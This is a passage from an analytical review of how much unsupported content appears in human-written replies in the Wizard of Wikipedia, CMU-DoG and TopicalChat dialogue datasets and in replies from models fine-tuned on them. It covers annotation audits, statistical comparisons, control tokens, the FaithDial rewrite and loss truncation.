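| Audit, experts | About 200 from training | Two linguistics students | 62.0% | 32.7% |
| Audit, crowd | 4,000 from training | Four crowd workers | 74.4% | At most 25.6% |
| FaithDial | About 25,000 from all parts of the dataset | Ten crowd workers | 71.4% | 20.9% |
| AIS | 192 from the test set, all after a question mark | Five trained annotators per reply | No such label | 15.6% |

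The 12-point gap between the audit's two figures is unlikely to be due to chance. Both samples were drawn at random from the same training data, and if the underlying rate were the same, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. The more likely explanation is that the crowd workers applied the labels more strictly than the students did. Their agreement of 0.75 does not contradict this, since it measures their agreement with each other, not with the students.

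The design of the crowd task may have contributed. The question about unsupported information gave "facts, opinions, feelings" as examples, and the instructions warned that a reply on the same topic as the snippet might still contain extra information. That question can be hard to answer. In one sample screen, the snippet lists motivations for vegetarianism, such as health and politics, and the apprentice has been a vegetarian since 1983. The wizard replies "That's great!" and asks which of these reasons applied. Someone looking for unsupported feelings might object to "That's great!", even though nothing in the reply is misleading.

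A general tendency of crowd workers to be strict does not explain the difference either. When two of the AIS researchers labelled small samples of answers and news summaries themselves, they were more critical than their annotators in ambiguous cases. A group's strictness seems to depend more on its training and instructions than on its expertise.

The FaithDial figure is close to that of the audit's crowd workers, but it is weak independent confirmation because the same research group ran both projects, with the same labels and similar annotator training. Some of the annotations may even be the same, since both papers report agreement of 0.75 on attribution and 0.61 on speech acts for three workers judging 500 replies.

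Much of the remaining gap with the AIS result comes from the labels. AIS annotators had no "generic" option, so a vague reply that conveyed no information from the source would normally count as not attributable. The AIS figure is therefore best compared with the share of faithful replies. FaithDial's 20.9% is about five points above the AIS figure, which has a margin of error of about five points. The students' 32.7% is well outside that margin.

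The choice of replies may also matter. Keeping only replies to questions should favour informative answers, but apprentices often asked about the wizard. In one example, the apprentice loves Kentucky and asks whether the wizard has been there. The wizard answers that they have visited a few times and that their parents come from there, and uses the snippet's phrase "south-central region". The snippet does not support the family history, so the reply is unfaithful. Rashkin and colleagues did not label an unfiltered sample, so the size and direction of the filter's effect are unknown.

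Using the same definition, the AIS annotators judged 87.8% of the interpretable gold responses in QReCC, a conversational question-answering dataset, to be attributable. The share was 91.0% for human-written descriptions of tables and 54.1% for summaries of news articles, which may sometimes refer to a headline or picture that accompanied the article. The low score for WoW must therefore have a lot to do with the replies themselves, not just the strictness of the annotators.

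Roughly 60% to 75% of WoW replies contain unsupported content under the audit's labels. Between a sixth and a third are fully supported, depending on who judges them and which replies they see.

### Whether WoW is the least affected

Later papers often rank the three datasets by how much hallucination they contain. *CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2024), which studies whether models trained on FaithDial pay attention to the conversation, describes WoW as "the least affected" by hallucination. The FaithDial paper calls WoW "relatively less hallucinated" and gives this as one reason for choosing to correct it. Both papers cite the 2022 audit, so the ranking is based on the expert labels for about 600 replies.

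Those labels do not show that hallucination is less frequent in WoW. A chi-squared test of the three totals (62.0%, 66.5% and 63.9%) gives a p-value of 0.64, which means that if all three datasets had the same underlying rate, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about 64% of the time. The students would have had to label around 1,800 replies per dataset to reliably detect a true difference of 4.5 points.

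The next table compares the datasets in pairs. Each cell gives the difference in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval. The intervals account for random sampling of the replies but not for labelling errors.

| Comparison | All hallucinations | Full hallucinations | All faithful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG minus WoW | 4.5 (−5 to 14) | 41.7 (33 to 50) | −12.4 (−21 to −4) |
| TopicalChat minus WoW | 1.9 (−8 to 11) | 27.1 (18 to 36) | −9.3 (−18 to −1) |
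| CMU-DoG minus TopicalChat | 2.6 (−7 to 12) | 14.6 (5 to 24) | −3.1 (−11 to 5) |

The intervals for the differences in total rate all include zero, but those for full hallucinations all exclude it. The difference in full hallucinations between WoW and CMU-DoG is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. Even the smaller difference between CMU-DoG and TopicalChat has a p-value of about 0.003.

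WoW also has a larger share of faithful replies than CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, although the evidence for the difference from TopicalChat is weaker. Its hallucination rate is still similar to theirs because it has fewer generic replies. Among replies that convey some information, about 65% are hallucinated in WoW, 77% in CMU-DoG and 73% in TopicalChat. By this measure, WoW looks somewhat better than CMU-DoG (p ≈ 0.02), but its difference from TopicalChat could be due to chance.

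The totals for the larger WoW samples, 74.4% and 71.4%, are both higher than the expert totals for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, but this does not reliably reverse the ranking because crowd workers never labelled the other two datasets. They found 12 points more hallucination in WoW than the students did, and they might well have found more in the other datasets too.

A filter in the data preparation also favours WoW. Dziri and colleagues removed the 6.2% of replies for which the wizard had not selected a sentence, and they describe no such step for the other datasets. If all of those replies were unsupported, including them would raise WoW's total from 62.0% to about 64%. Its rate of full hallucination would rise from 19.7% to about 25%, still far below the rates for the other two datasets.

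WoW can therefore fairly be called "least affected" in terms of how much of a typical reply lacks support, but not in terms of how many replies contain something unsupported. The amount of unsupported content mattered for the FaithDial project because workers could keep the supported part of a partial hallucination but had to discard a full one. The difference is little help to a developer who needs training data without invented content, because most WoW replies contain some too.

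### Possible causes of the differences

None of the audits varied one feature of a dataset while keeping the others fixed, so any explanation of why CMU-DoG and TopicalChat have more full hallucinations is conjecture. The existing figures do make some explanations more plausible than others.

In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues offer snippet length as the explanation for the differences between the datasets, but they cite other researchers' earlier work for this and did not test it on the dialogues. Length would explain why WoW, with 27 words per snippet, has the fewest full hallucinations, but not why CMU-DoG has more of them than TopicalChat, whose snippets are longer.

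The AIS results are another reason to doubt that length is the main cause. QReCC answers are based on passages of a paragraph or more, much longer than a WoW sentence, yet 87.8% of the answers are attributable, compared with 15.6% of WoW replies. The news articles are longer still, and annotators found just over half of their summaries attributable. People can evidently write faithfully from long texts when the task is to answer a question or summarize.

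How each project matched replies to snippets probably matters more. A WoW wizard chose one sentence just before writing, so the reply was likely to use at least part of it. That would produce many partial hallucinations and few full ones, as in the expert sample. In CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, workers saw a longer text and did not have to choose a sentence for each message.

The word overlap between the gold responses and their snippets fits this account. *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (Dziri, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the audit, reports this overlap using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The scores are 36.1 for WoW, 4.1 for CMU-DoG and 1.2 for TopicalChat. Part of the gap comes from how the score treats long snippets. With the usual form of ROUGE-L, a 20-word reply copied word for word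 from a 215-word snippet would score only about 17, because it leaves out most of the snippet. CMU-DoG's 4.1 is still far below that.

A supported reply can also look unsupported if it is matched with the wrong text. In CMU-DoG, the support may be in a section of the film's article shown earlier. For TopicalChat, it is unclear which version of the data the students sampled, because the audit describes the larger one and the thesis the smaller. If the larger version pairs some replies with several pieces of text, it will include pieces the writer never used. Both problems would inflate the rates for these two datasets and leave WoW mostly unaffected, though no one has measured by how much.

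Differences in the workers' roles may also explain the differences between the datasets. The WoW audit covers only wizards, whose job was to be knowledgeable. In TopicalChat and in nearly half of the CMU-DoG conversations, the two workers were equals, which may have encouraged them to swap impressions. In the other CMU-DoG conversations, only one worker had the document. Comparing the two kinds of CMU-DoG conversation would partly test this explanation, but the audit does not report their rates separately.

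The speech-act labels provide little evidence that films prompt more opinions than other subjects do, although the subject may matter, since it is hard to discuss a film without saying whether one liked it. The students found opinions, feelings or experiences in 56.2% of the fully hallucinated replies in CMU-DoG and in 61.5% of those in TopicalChat, which also covers subjects such as politics. With so few replies, this difference could easily be due to chance.

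CMU-DoG's instructions banned outside knowledge, yet its hallucination rate was no lower than in the other datasets. The ban may still have helped, since the rate might have been higher without it. The contrast with QReCC suggests that the purpose of the task has a large effect. In question answering, the text contains what the other speaker wants to know, while workers in the three dialogue datasets also had to make the conversation enjoyable. QReCC differs from those datasets in several other ways, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

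### The objection that this is ordinary conversation

Many replies that count as hallucinations would seem unremarkable to anyone reading the conversation. In an example from the thesis, an apprentice asks whether the wizard has ever had a broken heart. The snippet defines a broken heart as a metaphor for the intense stress or pain of great longing. The wizard replies that they had one last year after breaking up with their girlfriend, and that it was terrible. Most people would call this a good answer, and the worker who wrote it may have been telling the truth.

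Dziri and colleagues report that disclosure, the sharing of opinions, feelings or experiences, makes up more than half of the hallucinations in all three datasets (50.9% in WoW, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat). One could therefore object that the hallucination totals mostly measure how often people talk about themselves, and that the number of invented facts is much smaller.

The disclosure shares for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat must refer to full hallucinations only. The audit's charts break down speech acts separately for full and partial hallucinations. The CMU-DoG percentages fit a sample of 197 replies with 121 full hallucinations, and 56.2% is 68 of those 121. The TopicalChat percentages fit a sample of 205 replies with 96 full hallucinations, and 61.5% is 59 of those 96. Each dataset had 131 hallucinated replies when partial ones are included, and no whole number of replies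 out of 131 gives either percentage. Removing these shares from the total hallucination rates would leave between 25% and 30% of replies in each dataset, but that estimate is invalid because the total rates include partial hallucinations.

The 50.9% figure for Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) doesn't match the share of full hallucinations or the share of all hallucinations in a sample of 200 replies. It may come from the 4,000 replies that crowd workers labelled, in which case it could be either share.

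The audit's text does not give the share of partial hallucinations that were disclosure, so the next table shows a range for how much remains without disclosure. The lower figures assume that all partial hallucinations were disclosure, and the higher figures assume that none were. The WoW row also assumes that 50.9% refers to full hallucinations.

| Dataset | All hallucinations | Without disclosure, lower limit | Without disclosure, upper limit |
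|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 62.0% | 10% | 52% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 27% | 32% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 18% | 35% |

If WoW's share instead refers to all hallucinations, about 30% of its replies remain. The objection therefore accounts for at least half of the hallucinations in CMU-DoG and at least 45% of those in TopicalChat. For WoW, where most hallucinations are partial, the effect could range from small to very large.

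Dziri and colleagues say that edification is also common among the hallucinations, meaning that workers often added objective information, true or false, that the snippet did not contain. They also mention irrelevant questions and replies that acknowledge an unsupported claim. Some replies labelled as disclosure contain unsupported facts too, so removing every disclosure would also remove some of these. In one such reply, the wizard mentions a favourite surfing cove and then says that suitable waves are found mainly in the Pacific.

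Some partial hallucinations are very mild. A copy of the FaithDial documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes a WoW reply about a Madonna tour. According to the snippet, the tour began in Montreal on 9 September 2015 and ended in Sydney on 20 March 2016. The wizard says that it started in September 2015 and ran through March 2016, then adds, "Can you imagine being on the road that long?" The reply is labelled as both hallucination and entailment, and as both disclosure and question. All of its facts come from the snippet, and it adds only a friendly rhetorical question. However, the audit counted the bare question about liking hard rock as generic. A wizard could therefore receive a hallucination label for adding a harmless question to a correct fact, but avoid the label by asking a question alone.

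The auditors accept that sharing thoughts and feelings is natural in conversation, but argue that in these datasets it often means ignoring the snippet. The full hallucinations support this argument, since by definition those replies use nothing from the snippet. The argument is less convincing for WoW, where most hallucinated replies use the snippet and add something to it.

In the FaithDial paper, Dziri and colleagues also warn that a model trained on the data can reproduce a wizard's invented persona. A story about a breakup is false when a dialogue system tells it, even if it was true when the worker did. This argument holds however natural the original reply was. It applies more directly to personal disclosure than to additional facts, which may still be true when a model repeats them.

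A faithful system need not avoid all opinions. In WoW, 98.9% of the faithful replies stated objective information, but when workers rewrote the conversations for FaithDial, roughly a third of their faithful replies included opinions that the snippet supported. WoW thus has almost no such replies because of how its wizards chose to talk, not because snippets can't support opinions.

Rashkin and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether systems that mix information with entertainment should exist at all if users cannot tell which statements have a source. Readers can easily recognize a remark about the wizard's parents coming from Kentucky as personal, but a date or place name that a worker added from memory looks exactly like one from Wikipedia. Unsupported facts are therefore the more serious problem for users, even though personal disclosure is more common among the full hallucinations.

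## Annotated replies from trained models

Language models fine-tuned on WoW, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat also give many replies that their snippets do not support. In two annotation studies from 2022, models with no special training for faithfulness gave such replies roughly 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 62% to 67% for the crowd workers they learned from. But an earlier study of WoW found that its models were at least as faithful as the humans. All three studies tested models released between 2018 and 2021, which were far smaller than current chatbots.

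### GPT-2, T5 and DoHA

GPT-2 and T5 receive the snippet and the conversation as a single sequence of words, and their design doesn't treat the two differently. DoHA (Document Headed Attention) separates them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Salesforce built it from BART in *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation*. In BART, an encoder converts the input into numerical representations and a decoder writes the reply. The decoder uses attention, which weights parts of the input by their relevance to the next word.

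DoHA encodes the history once on its own and once together with the document. Each decoder layer then applies attention separately to the reply so far, the history, and the document. The document attention starts as a copy of the history attention, and the two can diverge during fine-tuning. This design should help the model find relevant information in a long text, but it doesn't discourage personal remarks, because the model is still trained to predict whatever the crowd worker wrote.

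DoHA showed little grounding benefit over plain BART when crowd workers compared their replies. The workers chose the reply that better combined information from the document with a good fit to the conversation. On CMU-DoG, they preferred DoHA in 34% of about 90 comparisons and BART in 23%, a gap that could be due to chance. On WoW, the two models tied on familiar topics, and BART was slightly ahead on new ones.

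### CTRL's control tokens

CTRL is meant to make replies faithful without replacing the training data. Rashkin and colleagues developed the method for WoW, borrowing the idea of control codes from an earlier language model, also named CTRL. They add three labels, called control tokens, to the start of the model's input. The tokens describe the gold response during training and the kind of reply the developers want at test time.

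| Property | Measure applied to the gold response | Possible tokens in training | Token at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective voice | A word list detects first-person singular pronouns | First person, no first person | No first person |
| Lexical precision | The share of the reply's words that also occur in the snippet | High, medium or low, each covering a third of the training replies | High |
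| Entailment | A classifier predicts whether the snippet entails the reply | Entailed, not entailed | Entailed |

A WoW conversation about cycling shows how the training tokens work. According to the snippet, the Tour de France has faced doping allegations since its first edition in 1903. The wizard agrees that Lance Armstrong should be ashamed, adds "I think a ton of people do it though", and paraphrases the snippet. The reply gets a first-person token because it contains "I". Just under half of its 30 words also occur in the snippet, close to the training average of 43%, so it probably gets a medium-precision token. The classifier should mark the reply as not entailed because of the added opinion.

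The model therefore still learns from this reply, but it learns to associate the opinion with those tokens. The training loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that the model also takes the tokens *c* as input, so the probability of each word becomes p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, e, c).

At test time there is no gold response to measure, so the developers set all three tokens to the values in the last column for every reply. Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the system generates replies until one passes all three checks or it has generated ten.

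On familiar topics in WoW's development set, the tokens cut the share of T5's replies in the first person from about 50% to 0.1% and raised the share that the classifier predicted to be entailed from 44% to 89%. These scores favour CTRL because the tokens are based on the same measures, so Rashkin and colleagues relied more on human ratings. Three people rated each of 100 replies per system from 1 to 5. With the tokens, T5's average rating rose from 3.66 to 4.64 for faithfulness and from 2.82 to 4.53 for objectivity, but fell from 4.84 to 4.66 for relevance.

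The control tokens are only rough proxies for faithfulness. In one example, the snippet credits Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois, with the concept for the George Foreman grill, and the user asks whether Foreman invented it himself. GPT-2 with control tokens replies, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". The answer is wrong, even though most of its words come from the snippet and it contains no first-person pronouns. The tokens can also make replies abrupt. When a user says they have no sense of balance and find even cycling hard, the same model recites that people also use unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking.

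### The BEGIN annotations

For the BEGIN benchmark, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2, T5, DoHA and a T5 version of CTRL on each of the three datasets. They gave the 12 resulting systems the snippet and only the previous turn from test conversations, and collected at least 1,000 replies from each system. For WoW, they used topics that did not occur in training. They removed toxic replies with an automatic filter, which left 12,288 replies.

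Three annotators labelled each reply, and the majority decided the final label. Dziri and colleagues dropped any reply that received three different labels. They had trained the annotators on two pilot batches of about 100 replies, and they checked the work after every 3,000. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.7.

| Label | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Not attributable | 70.1% |
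| Fully attributable | 23.5% |
| Generic | 6.4% |

The 70.1% figure depends on the mix of models. CTRL had by far the lowest share of unattributable replies, at 30.8%. If each model supplied about a quarter of the replies, the other three averaged about 83%, which is a better estimate for models that simply imitate their training data.

Models trained on TopicalChat gave the most unattributable replies, followed by those trained on CMU-DoG and then WoW. Dziri and colleagues describe this as consistent with the audits of human-written replies. The audits found high rates in all three datasets, but CMU-DoG had the highest total, and the totals do not reliably rank the datasets.

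The order in BEGIN matches the average length of the snippets, which are longest in TopicalChat and by far the shortest in WoW. Models may be worse at using the right part of a long text. With only three datasets, though, the match could easily be a coincidence, and the datasets also differ in how closely each snippet corresponds to the human-written reply.

### The amplification study

In their 2022 study of where hallucinations come from, Dziri and colleagues asked whether models hallucinate more than the people whose replies they learn from. They fine-tuned GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL on each dataset, this time building CTRL on GPT-2. The two linguistics students who had audited the human replies labelled 200 test replies for each combination of model and dataset, 1,800 in all.

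One test conversation opens with a user asking what the system thinks about cinematography, and the snippet defines the term. GPT-2 replies that it is studying cinematography and adds, "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now." The students labelled this reply a hallucination. DoHA replies that it enjoys "the science and art of motion-picture photography", a partial hallucination. CTRL begins "You're right", although the user has made no claim, and copies almost the whole definition. The students labelled this reply entailment.

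The table gives the percentages that Dziri and colleagues report. The generic column is what remains after subtracting the hallucinated and faithful replies.

| Dataset | Replies from | Full hallucination | Partial hallucination | All hallucinations | Faithful and cooperative | Faithful but uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | Humans | 19.7 | 42.3 | **62.0** | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
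| WoW | GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | **81.2** | 11.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| WoW | DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | **68.5** | 12.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| WoW | CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | **36.0** | 19.5 | 42.0 | 2.5 |
| CMU-DoG | Humans | 61.4 | 5.1 | **66.5** | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| CMU-DoG | GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | **81.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| CMU-DoG | DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | **72.5** | 8.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| CMU-DoG | CTRL | 62.5 | 4.5 | **67.0** | 13.5 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
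| TopicalChat | Humans | 46.8 | 17.1 | **63.9** | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |
| TopicalChat | GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | **79.0** | 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| TopicalChat | DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | **78.0** | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| TopicalChat | CTRL | 48.5 | 16.7 | **65.2** | 12.1 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

On WoW, CTRL hallucinated in 36.0% of its replies, compared with 81.2% for GPT-2, but 42.0% of CTRL's replies were supported by the snippet and did not suit the conversation. Dziri and colleagues found that most of these copied large parts of the snippet or all of it. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 11.7% for GPT-2 and 24.1% for humans.

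This verdict is much harsher than the relevance rating of 4.66 out of 5 that Rashkin and colleagues' raters gave CTRL. The two studies used different base models and different questions. Rashkin and colleagues asked whether a reply was a natural response to the previous utterance, and a reply that recites a definition may pass that test but still be uncooperative.

CTRL also did far worse in this study than in BEGIN. Its failure rate averaged 56% across the three datasets, compared with 30.8% in BEGIN. Even if every WoW reply from CTRL in BEGIN had been attributable, its failure rate on the other two datasets would have averaged only about 46%, well below the 65% to 67% here. One reason may be that T5 is a better base for the method than GPT-2. In Rashkin and colleagues' automatic tests on WoW, the classifier predicted that 89% of replies from T5 with control tokens were entailed, compared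 with 74% for GPT-2. The annotators and data preparation also differed, so the base model may not be the whole explanation.

The text of the amplification study wrongly says that GPT-2 "amplifies full hallucination" by 19.2%, 15% and 15.1% on WoW, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. These figures are the percentage-point increases in total hallucination, which includes partial hallucination. Full hallucination alone rose by 46.3, 14.1 and 23.7 points. On WoW, the error obscures how much GPT-2's replies differed from the human ones. Most human replies mixed supported and unsupported content, whereas two thirds of GPT-2's contained nothing from the snippet.

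### Does "amplify" fit the results?

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplify hallucination in every case except CTRL on WoW. To test this, the next table gives each model's total minus the human total. The differences are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals that account for the random sampling of replies but not for labelling errors.

| Model | WoW | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
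|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.2 (11 to 28) | 15.0 (6 to 24) | 15.1 (6 to 24) |
| DoHA | 6.5 (−3 to 16) | 6.0 (−3 to 15) | 14.1 (5 to 23) |
| CTRL | −26.0 (−35 to −17) | 0.5 (−9 to 10) | 1.3 (−8 to 11) |

GPT-2's increase is clear on all three datasets, but DoHA's is clear only on TopicalChat. CTRL's increases on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are too small to be evidence of amplification. The term "amplification" therefore fits four of the eight cases Dziri and colleagues apply it to.

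The totals understate the change for DoHA on WoW. Only 19.8% of its replies were faithful, compared with 32.7% of the human replies. This gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but generic replies account for part of it. CTRL also gave more full hallucinations on WoW than the humans did (31.0% against 19.7%), but its total was lower because it gave almost no partial hallucinations.

In all of these comparisons, the human replies came from the training data and the model replies from the test data, so the students never compared a person and a model answering the same message. If the test conversations gave fewer opportunities to use the snippet, models would look worse than humans even if they behaved identically. The training and test conversations come from the same collection projects, so a large difference is unlikely. Unfamiliar topics are not an obvious problem either.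 In Rashkin and colleagues' automatic tests, the classifier predicted that 34.2% of the replies from ordinary GPT-2 were entailed, whether or not the topic had occurred in training.

*Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation* includes a small comparison of model and human replies to the same messages. The researchers read 60 CMU-DoG replies from CoDR, a model similar to DoHA that combines the two encodings without the extra attention step. They judged 52 of the replies appropriate to the conversation and recorded whether each one, and the human reply to the same message, used the document.

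| | Model reply grounded | Model reply not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Human reply grounded | 21 | 2 |
| Human reply not grounded | 3 | 26 |

The model matched the human in 47 of the 52 cases. It gave 28 ungrounded replies and the humans gave 29, so it copied their behaviour without exaggerating it. The researchers note that the conversation often determines whether a grounded reply makes sense. For example, when someone remarks on how realistic a film's shark was, both the worker and the model reply that the film put them off the sea.

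This check is too small to overturn the larger study. The researchers chose the 60 replies to vary in similarity to the human reply, not to represent typical output. They also left out the eight inappropriate replies, where hallucination may be more common. They judged only whether each reply was grounded, with no separate category for replies that mix supported and unsupported content.

### Models more faithful than their training data

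The AIS annotations of WoW are a more serious challenge to the idea that models generally amplify hallucination. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge 200 replies from each of four systems and 200 human replies, all from the same part of the test set and all following a message with a question mark. The systems were Dinan and colleagues' original WoW model, T5, T5 with control tokens and resampling, and dodecaDialogue, a model trained on many dialogue tasks at once.

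| Replies from | Interpretable | Attributable, among interpretable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100.0% | 15.6% |
| Original WoW model | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| T5 | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| dodecaDialogue | 100.0% | 60.1% |
| T5 with controls | 99.5% | 92.4% |

Every system scored at least as high as the humans. The original model's lead of four points could be due to chance, but T5's lead of 24 points could not. T5 had no control tokens and learned from ordinary WoW replies, yet its replies were attributable about two and a half times as often as the human ones.

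The choice of messages alone cannot explain this gap, since all the human and model replies followed questions. But it may have favoured the models, because a worker would naturally answer a personal question from experience, while a model could repeat an irrelevant fact from the snippet and still pass, as AIS does not measure relevance.

In their earlier paper on control tokens, Rashkin and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-2 on WoW, and its replies stayed closer to the snippet than the human training replies did by two automatic measures. About 56% of the words in GPT-2's replies occurred in the snippet, compared with 43% for the human replies, and the classifier predicted entailment for 34% of GPT-2's replies and 23% of the human ones. GPT-2 did use the first person slightly more often (49% against 44%). Given these results, it is too simple to call T5 faithful and GPT-2 unfaithful.

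By contrast, the GPT-2 that Dziri and colleagues trained produced replies that overlapped less with the snippet than the human replies did, with a ROUGE-L score of 27.0 against 36.1. Both teams sampled replies with a threshold of 0.6, but their training differed. Rashkin and colleagues trained for three passes over the data and kept as much of the conversation as would fit, while Dziri and colleagues trained for seven passes on WoW and kept at most three previous utterances. Nobody has tested whether either difference matters, so for now the amplification on WoW is best regarded as a finding about one fine-tuned GPT-2 rather than GPT-2 in general.

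The case for amplification is stronger for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat because no comparable results contradict it. But it rests on one implementation of GPT-2 and about 200 replies per dataset there too.

### Proposed causes

Dziri and colleagues think their results suggest that "hallucination patterns are easier to learn than entailment". This is plausible for a model such as their GPT-2, because a reply like "I love that film" suits hundreds of conversations, while a good paraphrase has to change with every snippet. But a snippet also makes the next word easier to predict whenever the worker used it, which may be why T5 ended up more faithful than its training data.

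They suggest four reasons why models might hallucinate more than their training data, and leave all of them for future work:

- **Exposure bias.** During training, the model predicts each word from the worker's actual words so far. When it writes a reply, it continues from its own words, so an early mistake can lead to more. If GPT-2 begins with "I've been", a story about its career is a likely continuation, whatever the snippet contains.
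- **Noisy training data.** The training loss heavily penalizes a model for giving any gold response a very low probability. The model must therefore leave room for every kind of unsupported reply that workers wrote. Dziri and colleagues cite earlier research on summarization in which this made models unstable.
- **Random sampling.** The most likely reply may often be the faithful one, in which case drawing words at random would sometimes lead the model away from it.
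- **Pretraining.** The model may carry over habits and biases from the internet text it learned from before fine-tuning.

The study's results help narrow down these explanations. GPT-2 and CTRL had the same base model, conversations, kind of loss and sampling threshold, though some training settings may have differed. The main difference was CTRL's control tokens, and its hallucination rate was 45 points lower on WoW and about 14 points lower on each of the other datasets. Exposure bias, sampling and pretraining cannot make a high rate unavoidable, since all three were also present in CTRL. The result fits the noisy-data explanation better, because the tokens let the model distinguish supported from unsupported training replies.

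A sampling threshold of 0.6 discards the less likely words at each step, so it favours whatever type of reply is most common in the training data. If most workers open with a personal remark, the model may do so even more often than they did. If so, always choosing the most likely word would make hallucination worse, whereas under Dziri and colleagues' conjecture it would reduce it.

Pretraining is the least convincing of the four as a cause of higher overall hallucination rates. Dinan and colleagues' original WoW model lacked the large-scale pretraining of GPT-2 and T5. In Rashkin and colleagues' automatic tests, the share of its replies that the classifier predicted to be entailed dropped from 29% on familiar topics to under 10% on unfamiliar ones, while the shares for GPT-2 and T5 barely changed. Pretraining may well supply some of the false details in a model's replies, but it also seems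 to help the model use a snippet on a topic absent from its fine-tuning data.

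## Experiments on training data, objectives and decoding

The most direct way to test whether unsupported gold responses cause hallucination is to correct them and retrain the same model. Dziri and colleagues did this by correcting part of WoW to create FaithDial. In a human evaluation, T5 hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original WoW and in 23.2% after training on FaithDial. Unsupported training responses are therefore a major cause of hallucination, but cannot be the only one, because fewer than 6% of FaithDial's own responses are hallucinated.

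### How workers rewrote WoW

What workers had to change depended on how they had labelled the wizard's reply and on whether the snippet answered the apprentice:

- If the reply contained unsupported information, they replaced it with a paraphrase of something in the snippet.
- If the reply was generic, such as "That's nice", they added content from the snippet.
- If the reply was faithful but uncooperative, they made it respond to the apprentice and kept it faithful.
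- If the snippet did not answer the apprentice's question, they had the wizard admit it and return to the snippet.

FaithDial's annotators edited 21,447 wizard replies, or 84.7% of those they were given. A new reply often made the apprentice's next message incoherent, so they also edited 28.1% of the apprentices' messages. In one conversation about surfing, the apprentice originally asked where the wizard liked to surf, which makes no sense once the wizard has admitted to being a bot. The edited message asks about waves outside the ocean, which the wizard's next knowledge snippet happens to cover. Edits like this make a faithful reply easier to write, so FaithDial differs from Wizard of Wikipedia in the apprentice's messages as well as in the wizard's honesty.

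An automatic check made workers paraphrase the snippet instead of copying it. For example, one snippet defines homebrewing as brewing beer on a small scale for personal, non-commercial purposes, and the edited reply asks whether the partner brews just enough for themselves. The original and edited replies have a similar share of words in common with the snippet, but the edited ones copy much shorter runs of text.

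The finished dataset has 5,649 conversations. To check its quality, Dziri and colleagues had three new workers judge 500 edited replies. By majority vote, 94.4% were faithful (compared with 20.9% in the original WoW) and 5.6% were hallucinated.

### The effect of cleaner replies

For the human evaluation, three people rated 200 replies from each of eight systems, all to FaithDial test conversations. The drop from 55.8% to 23.2% is too large to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 24 to 42 percentage points). A larger training set cannot explain it either, because FaithDial's has about a quarter as many wizard replies as WoW's.

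Raters also scored the faithful replies from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness (how well they fitted the conversation) and engagingness. Training on FaithDial raised T5's average from 2.97 to 3.63 for cooperativeness and from 1.72 to 2.33 for engagingness. These gains suggest that a system need not invent things to be cooperative and engaging, although the workers had edited FaithDial's replies with both qualities in mind.

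The comparison doesn't show which edits mattered. FaithDial removed invented facts, but it also gave the wizard the persona of a bot, which rules out stories about a personal life. Personal disclosure made up a large part of the hallucinations in WoW, so much of the improvement may come from removing it. The human evaluation doesn't separate personal claims from invented facts. A tighter test would also use the same conversations before and after editing, rather than comparing FaithDial with all of WoW.

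### Loss truncation

If correcting the data takes too much work, an easier option is to ignore the worst examples during training. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, start from the problem that the usual word-prediction loss forces a model to assign probability to invalid replies as well as valid ones.

In a sample of 300 news headlines from a summarization dataset, 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A standard model's average loss was 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on those the article supported. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts. High loss was therefore a reasonable sign of unsupported content.

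Loss truncation uses this signal in three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data for a while, because losses are uninformative at the start.
2. Keep a record of the last 10,000 losses and find the threshold that separates the highest fraction *c* from the rest.
3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above the threshold.

Kang and Hashimoto justify the method with a bound on how easily an ideal classifier could tell the model's output from human text:

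TV(p̂, p_ref)² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²

TV is the total variation distance between the model's distribution p̂ and the human distribution p_ref. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ordinary training reduces, and p_t is the human distribution after removing a fraction *c* of the examples. If the model gives zero probability to a small share of human replies, the KL divergence is infinite when computed with p_ref but can remain small when computed with p_t.

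The bound concerns resemblance to human text, which is a poor target when most of the human text is unfaithful. On WoW, the method can improve faithfulness only if unsupported replies also tend to have higher losses. This is less certain than for the headlines, because most WoW replies are unsupported and stock remarks such as "I love that" are easy to predict.

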